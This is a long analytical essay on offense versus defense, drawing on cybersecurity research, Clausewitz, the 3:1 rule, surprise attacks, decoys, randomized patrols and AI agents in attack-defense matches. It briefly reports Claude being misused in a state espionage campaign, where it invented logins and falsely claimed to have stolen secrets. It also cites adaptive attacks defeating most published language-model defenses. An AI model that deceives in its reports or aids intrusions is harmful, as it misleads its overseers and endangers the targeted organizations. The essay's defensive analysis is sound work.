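An attacker can often discard work that fails, whereas a defender has to fix mistakes. Lohn counts the need for reliability as an advantage for attackers, because defenders must keep their systems running while they protect them. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent, crashing computers around the world and grounding airlines.

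*Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, a post on a personal blog, applies this argument to language models. An attacker can ask a model for twenty versions of a fraudulent email and discard nineteen. If each version has a 5 percent chance of being good enough, the attacker has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. The post also cites Anthropic's 2025 account of a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have stolen secrets that were already public. These errors wasted some of the attackers' time but didn't stop the campaign.

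Even a small rate of false alarms can be very expensive for a defender. Suppose a company's network records a million harmless events a day and an AI tool wrongly flags one in a thousand. At ten minutes each, checking the 1,000 false alarms would take 21 people working eight-hour days, even if nobody attacked the company. Making the tool less sensitive would save money but let more attacks through.

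Language models can also impose such burdens from outside. Happe and colleagues describe how a flood of AI-written bug reports overwhelmed the volunteers who maintain cURL, a tool for moving data across networks that billions of devices use. Generating a plausible false report takes seconds, while checking it takes hours or days. The share of valid reports fell from about 15 percent to 5 percent in 2025, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. AI-assisted reports later improved so much that the maintainers were spending hours a day checking useful ones.

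The reliability argument is structural where the defender has a service to keep running and the attacker doesn't. It is weaker when a failed attack exposes the attacker's tools, or when the attacker has to stay hidden for months. Defenders can also reduce the harm their errors cause. The blog post recommends letting AI models propose responses freely but limiting which ones they may carry out, and ensuring that staff can undo those actions. Wrongly disconnecting a computer matters much less if the tool can reconnect it a minute later. Such limits may slow the defense, as may legal limits on what defensive AI may do.

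### AI agents attacking and defending the same machines

In *Cybersecurity AI* (October 2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested attack and defense side by side in 23 matches on a hacking-competition platform. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent attacking the opponent's computer and another defending its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrative access to its computer, while the attacking agent started with only the target's network address.

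With two teams per match, there were 46 results for each role. The researchers compared how often the attacker broke in with three increasingly strict definitions of successful defense:

| Outcome | Share of 46 team runs |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker gained initial access | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| The defender patched a flaw and kept the service fully available | 23.9% |
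| The defender did both and no attacker got in | 15.2% |

Under the loosest definition, defenders did much better than attackers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). When defenders also had to keep the service running, the attackers' rate was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. It was also not significant under the strictest definition.

The drop from 54.3 to 23.9 percent is some of the best evidence for the reliability argument. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep the service fully available. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

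Balassone and colleagues describe the results under the stricter definitions as near-parity and say these results challenge claims that AI favors attackers. The sample is too small to support much confidence in parity. Under the strictest definition, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a defensive lead of 3.6 percentage points to an offensive lead of 29.7, so the lack of a significant difference is compatible with a large advantage for attackers.

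A failed attack also doesn't always count as a successful defense. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 computers, and the other 33 (72 percent) remained secure, but many of those 33 count as defensive failures in the table because the defender hadn't patched anything. An owner who cares only about keeping intruders out would say the defense usually worked, although in some matches the attacking agent was not very good.

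Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure of success at equal spending is the closest match for this design, because both roles had the same model and time limit. But the study reports costs per team, not per agent, so it can't show which role was cheaper. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software the agents ran on. Newer models have since completed much longer attacks, so the 28.3 percent figure is a poor guide to what attackers can do now. The finding that the result depends on how one defines a successful defense is more likely to hold.

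### Copies and the cost per success

A defender can copy a good countermeasure, which a comparison of one attack with one defense leaves out. If a patch costs $100,000 to develop and protects a million computers, development costs ten cents per computer. A vaccine also spreads its development cost over everyone who receives it. According to Happe and colleagues, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and each fix could reach every user through an ordinary update.

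Attackers can copy their tools too, so the advantage depends on whether running an attack on one more target costs less than installing the patch there. An automatic browser update costs almost nothing, which can favor the defender. Attackers can have the advantage in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, where Hendrycks and colleagues note that machines may go unpatched for years because they can't be switched off or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Attackers also have to replace some of their tools, since an attack often loses value once defenders have seen it.

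A fair comparison uses the cost per success, which for an attacker is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* found that about 90 percent of the attack drones Russia launched at Ukraine up to December 2024 failed to reach their targets. At $35,000 per drone, Russia paid roughly $350,000 for each target it struck. A $4 million Patriot that stops a drone about to hit its target therefore prevents a strike that would cost Russia about $350,000 to replace. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is about 1:11, which still favors the attacker, but much less than the 1:114 ratio based on the price of one drone.

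Costs per success are harder to obtain for cyberattacks. Happe and colleagues cite research that found that when attackers hide malicious code in software patches, attacking costs about a thousandth as much as defending. That figure covers only one kind of attack and can't stand for cyber operations in general. Lohn found that estimates of the cost of an offensive operation span six orders of magnitude, so a general figure would be unreliable. If the lowest estimate were $1,000, the highest would be $1 billion, and the cost-exchange ratio against a $1 million defense could be anything from 1:1,000 to 1,000:1.

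## The defender's home advantage

Comparisons of costs leave out the location of the attack, which is usually ground the defender owns. Home advantage is the benefit a defender gets from designing, observing and controlling that ground. Lohn attributes the 3:1 rule of land warfare to trenches, walls and artillery on hilltops. He thinks the advantage may be even larger in computer networks, because people built them and can rebuild them.

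### Clausewitz on defense as the stronger form of war

The Prussian general Clausewitz, in *On War*, which appeared in 1832, argued that defense is the stronger form of war. He set aside numbers, courage and discipline, because they help an attacker as much as a defender. He was therefore comparing the two roles, much as Garfinkel and Dafoe do when they hold investment equal. His case has five main premises:

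1. Keeping is easier than taking. A defender only has to preserve what it has, while an attacker has to conquer something.
2. Unused time helps the defender. In *Offence and Defence*, the chapter that opens the argument, he writes that the defender "reaps where he has not sowed". Every pause in the attack, whether it comes from error, fear or laziness, leaves the defender in possession.
3. Ground helps the defender, who can study it, hide in it and watch the attacker approach along the roads.
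4. An attacker can surprise the defender once, with the attack as a whole. The defender can spring new surprises throughout the battle by choosing where and how to hit back.
5. An attacker grows weaker as he advances, because he leaves his depots behind and has to garrison what he takes. In 1812 Napoleon's army crossed into Russia with 500,000 men and had 120,000 left to fight at Borodino.

He also points out that a commander with two armies attacks with the stronger and defends with the weaker, which makes sense only if defending takes less strength. This is better evidence of what generals believed than of whether they were right. A state may also defend simply because it wants nothing from its neighbor.

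Clausewitz's history of tactics is less one-sided than his conclusion. By his account, attackers gained the upper hand three times between the Thirty Years' War and his own day, each time by learning to maneuver in ways the old defense couldn't handle. The third time, they massed against a few points of a line that had become too long and thin. Defenders then changed their methods, and he expected the terrain to restore their advantage. Even in his view, defenders can lose a structural advantage for years by using the terrain badly.

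Of the five premises, the one about ground applies best to computer networks. The premise about repeated surprise also applies, since a network's owner can move data, change passwords or plant false targets while an intruder is inside. The premise about ground is much weaker in biology, because nobody can redesign the human body before an attack.

Whether keeping something is easier than taking it depends on the attacker's objective. An intruder who wants to control a network for months has to hold it while the owner tries to remove him. A thief who copies a file doesn't have to hold anything, and the file is no longer secret even though the owner still has the original.

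A defender can use a quiet month to fix flaws before a break-in, but an intruder who is already inside undetected can use it to explore. States break into other countries' infrastructure in peacetime partly because, as Lohn says, such campaigns take so long to prepare.

The attacker's exhaustion is the part of Clausewitz's argument that applies least well to cyberattacks, because software doesn't tire or need food. His argument also has the defender wait for the blow and then return it, but a company can usually only expel an intruder from its own network, because only states can claim a right to hack back.

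### The dispute over the 3:1 rule

The 3:1 rule seems to quantify the defender's advantage. Lohn takes it from a 1989 article by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who had been arguing since 1982 that the Soviet Union couldn't win a quick war in Central Europe. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts what followed. Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, criticized Mearsheimer's reliance on the rule and cited Trevor Dupuy's research on past battles. Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data, and Dupuy replied in the summer of 1989, after which the journal *International Security* closed the debate. The institute credits Dupuy with exposing Mearsheimer's errors, but it bears his name and may not be impartial.

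People use the three-to-one rule to make different claims. Some mean the strength an attacker needs at the point where he tries to break through. In the U.S. Army's version, according to the Dupuy Institute, a defender outnumbered three to one still wins half the time. Others use the rule to predict casualties, and the Dupuy Institute found contradictory predictions that the attacker will lose three times as many men as the defender, the same number, or a third as many.

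The Army's version of the three-to-one rule fits the historical record poorly. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) counts the men on each side in battles that mostly ended within a day. Attackers with roughly a quarter to a half of the defender's numbers won seven of 13 battles. In the Dupuy Institute's data from 1600 to 1991, attackers won more often than not at odds of two to one or even lower. The rule may have come from the American Civil War, and the Dupuy Institute does report that, among 49 battles of that war, attackers with just under half the defender's numbers never won.

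Defense could still have a structural advantage despite these figures, because commanders choose when to attack. An outnumbered general will mostly attack when he has better troops or expects to surprise the enemy. In one set of battles that includes the 1991 Gulf War, all four failed attacks were Iraqi, probably more because of differences between the armies than because the Iraqis were attacking.

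The overall force ratio can also differ from the ratio at the decisive point. Suppose both armies have 60,000 men, and the defender puts 10,000 in each of six sectors. The attacker can send 30,000 against one sector and 6,000 against each of the others. The ratio is then 1:1 overall but 3:1 where the attacker means to break through.

Dupuy and Mearsheimer both thought that position helps the defender, but they disagreed about whether a single ratio could express how much. According to the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy thought raw numbers meant little until they were adjusted for surprise, terrain, troop quality and the advantage of a defensive posture. After these adjustments, the side with more combat power always won. A record that perfect suggests he may have fitted the adjustments to battles whose outcomes he already knew.

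### What the owner of a network controls

Defenders set a network's connections, access permissions, password rules and firewalls. They can also decide not to build something convenient or useful because it is too risky. Lohn's examples are connecting a nuclear arsenal to the open internet and letting air traffic controllers fly an unresponsive aircraft from the ground. Secure backups and paper ballots limit the damage from a successful attack.

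Some of these limits apply to an attacker however intelligent it is. Nobody can copy data out of a network faster than the connection allows. If the network's only outbound connection carries ten megabits per second, copying out a terabyte takes more than nine days.

Owners can openly record what enters their network, which programs run on each machine and what each user does, while an intruder has to gather the same information without being noticed. But defenders often discard potentially useful records because their staff don't have time to read them. Lohn expects AI to help with this if attackers can't deceive it.

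A defender can also install as much memory and computing power next to its data as it can afford. It can easily search a gigabyte of software for flaws, whereas an intruder would risk discovery by searching it there or sending it elsewhere. The intruder's difficulty is the closest thing in a network to Napoleon's supply problem. An intruder's AI agent must either be small enough to run unnoticed on the victim's machines or keep contacting a larger model outside over a connection the defender can cut.

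The defender has this advantage only inside their own network. An attacker who looks for flaws in open-source software on their own computers faces none of these restrictions. Even inside the network, the larger model doesn't necessarily win, because hiding a program is a different task from finding a hidden one.

The owners of machines can slow activity on them, as some layers of defense do, or stop it altogether, if necessary by cutting the power. A company that runs an AI on its own machines can do this to the AI.

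Defenders also benefit from outnumbering attackers and from the law. Nearly everyone has a computer to defend, but few people attack one. When one defender discovers a new attack technique, security software can quickly warn the rest. Attackers who share a technique risk revealing it to defenders, who read the same forums. Lohn adds that governments often spy on hackers, so the security software on hackers' own machines is unusually likely to discover new methods. Attackers also risk arrest or retaliation.

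These last benefits depend on circumstances and are less reliable than ownership of the network. Criminals whose home country protects them have less to fear from the law, and a flaw in hardware may be hard to fix even after everyone knows about it.

### Decoys against professional penetration testers

An owner can reshape a network by filling it with machines that exist only to mislead intruders. *The Tularosa Study* (2019) tested this in what its researchers believed was the largest experiment of its kind on professional red teamers, people organizations pay to attack their own networks. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analyzed how far these attackers got.

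The 139 participants worked alone for a day, each on an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which answered scans almost as real machines would but couldn't be broken into. The researchers told some participants that there might be deception on the network, whether or not it contained decoys. They left 16 people out of the analysis, mostly because of problems with data collection or a late start, and randomly assigned participants made up these four groups:

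| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported (average) | EternalBlue alerts on real machines (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

(EternalBlue is an attack on a Windows flaw that the researchers had deliberately left open on several machines.)

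Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successful exploits. The paper gives the two groups with decoys a combined average of 1.4, which is impossible if their separate averages are 2.3 and 1.9, but on either set of figures they did much worse than participants without decoys. The evidence on stolen files is weaker. Thirteen participants without decoys copied valuable files out of the network, compared with six who faced decoys. The paper's discussion calls this difference significant, but the p-value was 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

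The attackers seem to have been unable to tell real machines from fake ones. Half the machines on the decoy networks were fake, and 52 percent of the commands that contained a machine's address contained the address of a decoy, which is roughly what random choice would produce. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

The warning didn't help the attackers avoid the decoys. Warned participants set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes on average, apparently because they went looking for the deception, while unwarned participants took 21 minutes. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys needn't be secret to work and may work better when attackers know about them. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, though one participant in that group complained of a network "filled with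 deception".

Decoys also work as alarms. Every participant who faced them triggered a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. False alarms should be rare, because legitimate users have no reason to contact a decoy. However, the chance of detecting an intruder depends heavily on the number of decoys. On a network with 50 real machines, an intruder who contacts five machines at random will avoid every decoy about 3 percent of the time if there are 50 decoys, and 61 percent of the time if there are five.

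Nobody was watching the alarms during the experiment, so it didn't test whether defenders would have caught the intruders in time. Participants also had only one day, while more than half said their usual jobs last a week or more. More convincing decoys might have worked better than these simple ones. Some of the effect came from confusion and frustration, which an AI agent might not experience, although it would still waste attempts on machines it could never break into.

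### Delay and friction

An owner can make an intruder wait instead of wasting his time with false targets. In a 2025 summary, CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, argues that this power could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. The summary covers the same research that Lohn reports, so the two sources aren't independent.

A fixed delay helps defenders more as both sides speed up. Suppose an intruder needs two hours to reach and encrypt a company's files, and the defenders need four hours to notice and remove him. If the company requires an hour's wait before anyone can encrypt files in bulk, the intruder still finishes in three hours, before the defenders can remove him. Now suppose AI makes both sides ten times as fast. The intruder would still win without the wait, because his work takes 12 minutes and the defenders need 24. But the wait still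 lasts an hour, so he needs 72 minutes, and the defenders remove him 48 minutes before he would finish.

CSET's two conditions are that AI must reliably perform the security tasks that now overwhelm defenders, and that defenders must keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and attack methods. If AI sped up only the intruder in this example, the defenders would still need four hours and the 72-minute attack would succeed. The delay must also cover every route, because an intruder who found a way to encrypt the files without triggering it would once more need only 12 minutes.

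Delays interfere with legitimate work, and stronger measures can do more harm than the intruder. Lohn warns against letting defensive AI wipe a device or shut down a service too freely, since an attacker who tricks the AI could use those powers against its owner.

CSET calls the defensive advantage "far from guaranteed". AI components may themselves be easy to attack, and they may concentrate too much information or control in one place. Removing manual controls would make it harder to keep systems working during an attack. For instance, a self-driving car without a steering wheel is of little use once its software fails.

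### Ownership is not knowledge

The main objection to the home advantage argument is that owners often don't know their own networks. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who led hacking operations at the US National Security Agency, as saying that his team put in the time to know a network "better than the people who designed it and the people who are securing it". Joyce said the owners knew which technologies they had intended to use, while his team knew which ones were actually there.

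Dragos, a company that sells security to industry, argues for the defender's side in *The Myth of the Adversary Advantage*. The paper says that defenders know the network while attackers have to explore it as they go, except when the attackers have gathered information about it beforehand.

Joyce's team had time, money and great skill, so its success doesn't show that attackers have the better role. Equally determined owners could have learned the same facts more easily, since they could inspect any machine without fear of being thrown out. But an attacker can succeed knowing less than the defender. Suppose a company has 10,000 devices and its inventory is 97 percent complete. The company may know its network far better than any outsider, yet an intruder needs to find only one vulnerable device among the 300 missing from the inventory.

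Such gaps have ordinary causes. A company that buys a competitor inherits old systems whose designers may have left long ago. Employees mix personal and work devices, especially at home. Even Zero Energy's designers missed the mistake in their own router.

Suppliers also control part of what a company must defend. A company may buy antivirus software from one firm and protection against floods of traffic from another, so no single defender sees everything. Lohn notes that a small supplier can give attackers an easy way into a better-protected customer.

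An insider shares the defender's home advantage. An employee recruited by a foreign state may know which machines are decoys and which alarms the night shift ignores. Insiders need less technical skill than outside attackers because they already have access, and even loyal insiders can do serious damage by mistake.

### What a defender has to do

Owning a network makes it easier and safer to study and change, but the defender still has to do that work. Zeltser's *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage* starts with a continuously updated inventory of machines, software, outside services and user accounts that records what each is for. The defender can then turn off what nobody needs and fix the flaws in the rest, starting with the most dangerous.

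The next step is to decide where attackers will have to pass. At Agincourt in 1415, the English stood in a field between woods, so a much larger French force had to attack on a narrow front. Zeltser compares this to making employees sign in to all outside services through one well-guarded system. But a single system that guards every service also risks a common-cause failure.

Dragos puts more weight on dividing the network into segments and watching the traffic between them than on patching. Its example is the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited, using EternalBlue, to spread around the world. A patch was available before the worm appeared, but the vulnerable service should never have been open to the internet. Segmentation can also contain a zero-day attack, which patching can't stop.

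Delays and alarms help only if someone, or some reliable AI, uses the extra time to respond. Large organizations can keep staff on duty around the clock, but most organizations can't. Lohn thinks widely available AI with expert skill could let every organization configure its defenses as well as the best-defended companies do now. Small organizations might then become harder to attack than large ones, because they have less to defend. He also reports the common view that the best attackers can breach any target given enough time. That would still be true of expert AI attackers unless defenders had already found most of the flaws or removed them by design.

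## The claim that novelty and initiative favor the attacker

A defender prepares the ground for the attacks it expects. An attacker can respond with a new method or strike when nobody is ready. Slogans about the attacker's advantage tend to conflate novelty, initiative and surprise. Novelty means that the defender has never seen the method before. Initiative means that the attacker chooses the target, the time and the method. Surprise means that the defender does not expect an attack at that moment.

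An attacker can have novelty, initiative or surprise without the other two. Lohn notes that a ground invasion can force a country's hackers to counterattack. If they use a previously unknown flaw against an invader who expects them to attack, they have novelty but not surprise or initiative, because the invasion determined whom they attack and when. When the United States bombed Afghanistan in 2001, it had initiative but little novelty or surprise. It had publicly threatened to attack unless the Taliban handed over al-Qaida's leaders, and Wirtz notes in *Theory of Surprise* that the war itself did not really surprise the Taliban. A lost patrol that walks into an enemy camp in fog and starts shooting has only surprise, because its rifles are ordinary and it chose neither the place nor the time.

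The distinction between surprise, novelty and initiative matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Good intelligence can prevent surprise without revealing how to stop a new weapon. A guard who keeps changing her route takes away some of the attacker's initiative, even if she doesn't know when the attack will come.

### The argument from novelty

The argument that novelty favors attackers has three premises:

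1. Defenders build their defenses against attacks they know about.
2. Nobody can list the attacks that nobody has thought of.
3. Once a new attack appears, developing a countermeasure takes time.

If all of these hold, defenders have no response prepared the first time a new method is used, and the attacker keeps the benefit until they have one. Zero-days survive for years on average, so the benefit can last a long time.

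The second premise is true by definition, but it covers fewer attacks than it seems to. Many methods that shocked their victims had already been identified by someone. British carrier aircraft crippled Italian battleships in harbor at Taranto a year before Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Defenders often have difficulty taking one threat on a long list seriously. The Forge, an Australian defense website, quotes the political scientist Richard Betts as saying that the only thing less probable than war is a war that starts as expected.

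Most attackers also don't need anything new. Dragos says intruders typically get in by tricking users or reusing stolen passwords. Attackers widely exploited the flaws behind the Conficker worm and, later, WannaCry only after patches were available. Novelty matters more against a well-defended target, where ordinary methods fail. According to Lohn, attackers increasingly rely on zero-days, possibly because defenders are better prepared than they used to be. If so, better defenses make the argument from novelty more important, but they also leave fewer attackers with the ability to use new methods.

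At Pearl Harbor, a new method gave Japan a temporary advantage. By Wirtz's account, the first wave of Japanese aircraft seems to have suffered few losses, but by the time the second wave left, about two hours later, Japan had lost 29 planes. Six months after Pearl Harbor, the Japanese navy tried to ambush the Americans near Midway. The Americans now knew what a carrier strike could do, their intelligence service had worked out what was coming, and they won decisively. Comparing the two battles can't show how much novelty alone contributed, because Japan had lost both novelty and surprise by Midway.

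Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine in 2022 are an example of a new weapon that fell short of many people's high expectations. Hacking was still fairly untested in a full-scale invasion. Lohn thinks the modest role of the cyberattacks, and Russia's preference for conventional weapons, lend some credence to the claim that cyber operations offer attackers less than people had believed. But if the main obstacle was the months of preparation that such attacks need, the failure was in the planning rather than the weapon. Russian hackers had also been attacking Ukrainian networks for years, so the case is an imperfect test of novelty, as their methods were less new to Ukraine than to most countries.

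### Why victims miss the warnings

Most of the literature on surprise is about how wars begin. Betts, in *Surprise Attack*, argued that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders don't believe the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. INSS (2025), the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, likewise finds that reliable warning existed before China's attack in Korea in 1950 and before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, but the victims misread it. In the Korean case, according to War on the Rocks, General MacArthur and his staff thought Chinese intervention was possible but irrational, so they refused to act.

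In INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, Azar Gat lists 13 twentieth-century attempts to open a war by surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and says that all of them achieved surprise. Often the victims could see the troops massing but explained it in ways that made sense at the time. In 1990 the United States and Kuwait thought that Iraq was bluffing to win a disputed oil field. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence thought that Syria had moved its army up because it feared an Israeli attack, after Israel had shot down 12 Syrian planes. The Soviet Union disguised its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia as an exercise.

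The record of 13 out of 13 probably overstates how well surprise works, because an attacker who sees an alert defender can wait. If attackers go ahead only when the defender looks unready, the list omits the occasions when good warning led them to hold off, which could explain much of the record. Gat considers the objection that attackers can wait but dismisses it because he finds a perfect record remarkable even so. His own exception is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when American intelligence announced the attack in advance and even gave a date. Ukraine's government still took the Russian build-up for an attempt at coercion.

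The rarity of attacks helps explain why leaders disbelieve warnings. Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, compared the problem to choosing between two parrots. One predicts war every day, and the other predicts peace and has been right for thousands of days in a row. Suppose that an attack comes on one day in 3,000, and that a warning system raises the alarm before 90 percent of attacks but also on 1 percent of ordinary days. Only about 3 percent of its alarms are then real, so a leader who ignores them all will be right about 97 times in 100. But even a leader who correctly judges that an alarm is probably false should act on it if being caught unprepared would do more than about 34 times as much harm as a false alert, assuming that the alert would prevent that harm.

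Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy and intelligence, argued that weakness can also help an attacker achieve surprise. A weak country can't win a long fight, so it is drawn to plans that would work only against an unprepared enemy. The stronger side judges such a plan by how it would go against an alert army, concludes that it is absurd, and stops watching for it. Handel called this a paradox: "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems". The plan then becomes less risky for the attacker because the defender hasn't prepared for it.

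The Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023 fits this claim well. Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise* cites reports that Israeli intelligence had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas was training for at least part of it. Officials did not dispute the reports. They judged that Hamas could breach the border in a few places at most and that the army would deal with anyone who got through. Hamas breached it in about 30 places, on a holiday when the units guarding the border were at half strength.

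Handel's theory explains less about strong attackers, and several countries on Gat's list, such as the Soviet Union in 1968 and Iraq in 1990, were far stronger than their victims. Any attacker, weak or strong, knows the date of the attack, while the defender has to guess it. This part of the advantage comes from being the attacker, but its size depends on what the defender believes.

### How much surprise decides

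Handel argues that surprise temporarily lowers the victim's resistance. Wirtz makes the stronger claim that complete surprise removes the opponent from the battlefield for a while. An army that meets no resistance can calculate its arrival time from the speed of its trucks. This advantage ends when the opponent is able to respond again. On September 11, 2001, the hijackers of the fourth plane lost control of their mission once the passengers learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes.

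The outcomes of Gat's 13 cases are mixed. In five, the attacker was defeated or lost what it had seized (North Korea in 1950, Argentina in 1982, Iraq in 1990, and Germany and Japan in 1941). In four, the attacker got most of what it wanted (Japan in 1904, China in 1962, Israel in 1967 and the Soviet Union in 1968). The other four are hard to classify. Surprise thus doesn't guarantee winning the war, but the record also doesn't support the view that it never matters in the end.

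Surprise can decide a conflict if the attacker reaches its objective before the defender recovers, or if the first blow destroys what the defender needs to respond. Israel did the latter on the first morning of the 1967 war with an air strike on Egypt's air force. Hamas did neither in 2023 if its objective was to take and hold the land between Gaza and the West Bank, since its fighters got about halfway. But it did achieve its secondary aims before the Israeli army could respond, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. War on the Rocks describes a similar possibility in which a sudden, disabling cyberattack leaves American leaders to choose between war and a political compromise.

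Defenders can also limit the damage from an attack they fail to predict. In the days before the Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence still expected no war, but the army sent another armored brigade to the Golan Heights because of what Syria was able to do there. The number of tanks rose from 77 to 177. Gat believes that this reinforcement and a decision earlier that year to move a reserve brigade's camp closer saved the Golan. He accepts that Israel can't keep its reserves mobilized all the time, so this kind of preparation has to be selective, and an attacker can look for a place that wasn't reinforced.

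### Ten sites and three guards

Defenders make choices too, so whether initiative favors the attacker depends on which side chooses after seeing what the other has done. In Lohn's examples, the attacker waits until winter to shut down a power grid, or waits for the disclosure of a new flaw that leaves many targets weaker than usual.

Suppose there are ten equally valuable sites and three guards. Each guard can protect one site completely, and the attacker strikes one site. If the attacker sees where the guards are, it picks one of the seven unguarded sites and always succeeds. If neither side sees the other's choice and the guards pick sites at random, the attacker succeeds 70 percent of the time. If the guards see the attacker coming and can reach the site first, the attacker never succeeds. The weapons, budgets and number of guards are the same in all three cases.

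Small changes in what the attacker can see or do have large effects:

| Situation | Attacker's chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| Sees all the guards before choosing | 100% |
| Checks one site first, then chooses | 93% |
| Knows how guards choose, but not today's choice | 70% |
| Sees nothing | 70% |
| Sees nothing, strikes two sites at once | 93% |
| Guards see the attack coming, up to three sites | 0% |
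| Guards see the attack coming, four sites or more | 100% |

Safely checking one site helps an attacker exactly as much as a second simultaneous attack, because in both cases the attacker fails only if both sites are guarded. Reconnaissance that the defender can't detect is therefore very useful to an attacker who can make only one attempt.

Software defenders often have to commit to a defense first, where attackers can see it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models and found that attackers who adapted their methods to these defenses defeated most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

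### Randomized patrols

The table also shows how choosing at random helps the defender. An attacker who has watched the guards for a year and knows exactly how they choose, but can't see today's choice, succeeds only 70 percent of the time. Researchers have built on this idea with security games, in which a defender with too few guards commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker learns them and then picks the best target.

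The probabilities should depend on what each site is worth. Suppose one guard protects two airport terminals, and an attack would do $30 million of damage at the first and $10 million at the second. If the guard always stands at the first, the attacker goes to the second and does $10 million of damage. If the guard tosses a coin, the attacker goes to the first and does $15 million on average. The guard does best by standing at the first terminal 75 percent of the time. The expected damage is then $7.5 million at either terminal, so knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker.

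A defender often doesn't know whether an attacker has been watching. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, showed that in a large class of security games the defender doesn't need to know, because the best plan against an attacker who knows how likely each site is to be guarded is also a best reply to one who doesn't. Their proof requires that a guard who can cover a group of sites could also cover any part of the group. When they simulated games that break this rule, the result still nearly always held. It failed much more often when the attacker could strike several targets at once, so in that case the defender may need to know how much the attacker can see.

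Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used such a system since August 2007. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe how their program, ARMOR, chose which roads into the airport would have checkpoints and, from that November, which terminals would have dog patrols. The police had previously used each checkpoint on alternate days, a pattern anyone could have learned by watching for a week. People are bad at making random choices even when they try. Officers could overrule ARMOR, but it warned them if their changes made the schedule much worse.

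In the researchers' simulations, three dog teams placed by ARMOR did better than six placed with equal probability everywhere. That result depends on the values the researchers gave each target. The evidence from the airport is weak. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car, but Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment and that the schedule may not have led to the arrests.

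Randomization reduces the value of initiative but does little against novel attacks. ARMOR's designers had to tell it which roads and terminals an attacker might use. If they had listed ten sites and missed an eleventh, an attacker who found it would succeed every time, however the guards rotated among the ten.

### Defenses that do not depend on the method

Some defenses work even when the defender has not anticipated the method of attack. They are counterexamples to the premise that defenders prepare only for attacks they know about, and they matter most against an attacker who is much better than the defender at inventing new ones. But each defense still depends on some assumption, and such an attacker would look for a way around it.

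Isolation is the simplest defense. An outsider can't exploit a new flaw in a computer that no signal from outside can reach. Dividing a network into segments applies the same idea on a smaller scale. Isolation works only if the defender has found every connection, including the people who carry things in and out. The Stuxnet malware reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives. An inventive attacker would therefore try to deceive or recruit staff, which is slower and riskier than sending data.

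Backups protect against destruction of any kind, since restoring a file doesn't require knowing how the attacker deleted it. They don't protect against theft, and they fail if the attacker can reach them or has been quietly corrupting the data since before the oldest copy was made. An offline copy that is years old would survive even a very clever attacker, though the owner would lose everything added since. The ability to run a system by hand is also a kind of backup, but Lohn warns that people may lose the skill as AI takes over the work.

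Protective equipment is a good defense against novel pathogens. The same respirator works against many airborne pathogens, so being better at inventing new ones helps an attacker little against people already wearing respirators. The attacker might instead choose a pathogen that spreads through food or insects, or one that spreads for weeks without symptoms, so that people don't put their respirators on in time.

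A proof of correctness is the strongest defense against a clever attacker, but it covers the least. It shows mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input, including inputs nobody has thought of, so ingenuity can't find an exception. Lohn argues that even a superhuman attacker would have fewer routes of attack if AI increased the share of systems with such proofs. But a proof assumes that the specification is right and that the hardware behaves as described, and it can't stop an administrator from giving away a password.

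### Failed inventions and inventive defenders

New methods often fail the first time because their inventors can't rehearse against the real defenders without warning them. Plans that depend on surprise also leave little room for error. Wirtz points out that the September 11 hijackers were too few to control a plane full of determined passengers, but that sending more would have made them more likely to be discovered beforehand.

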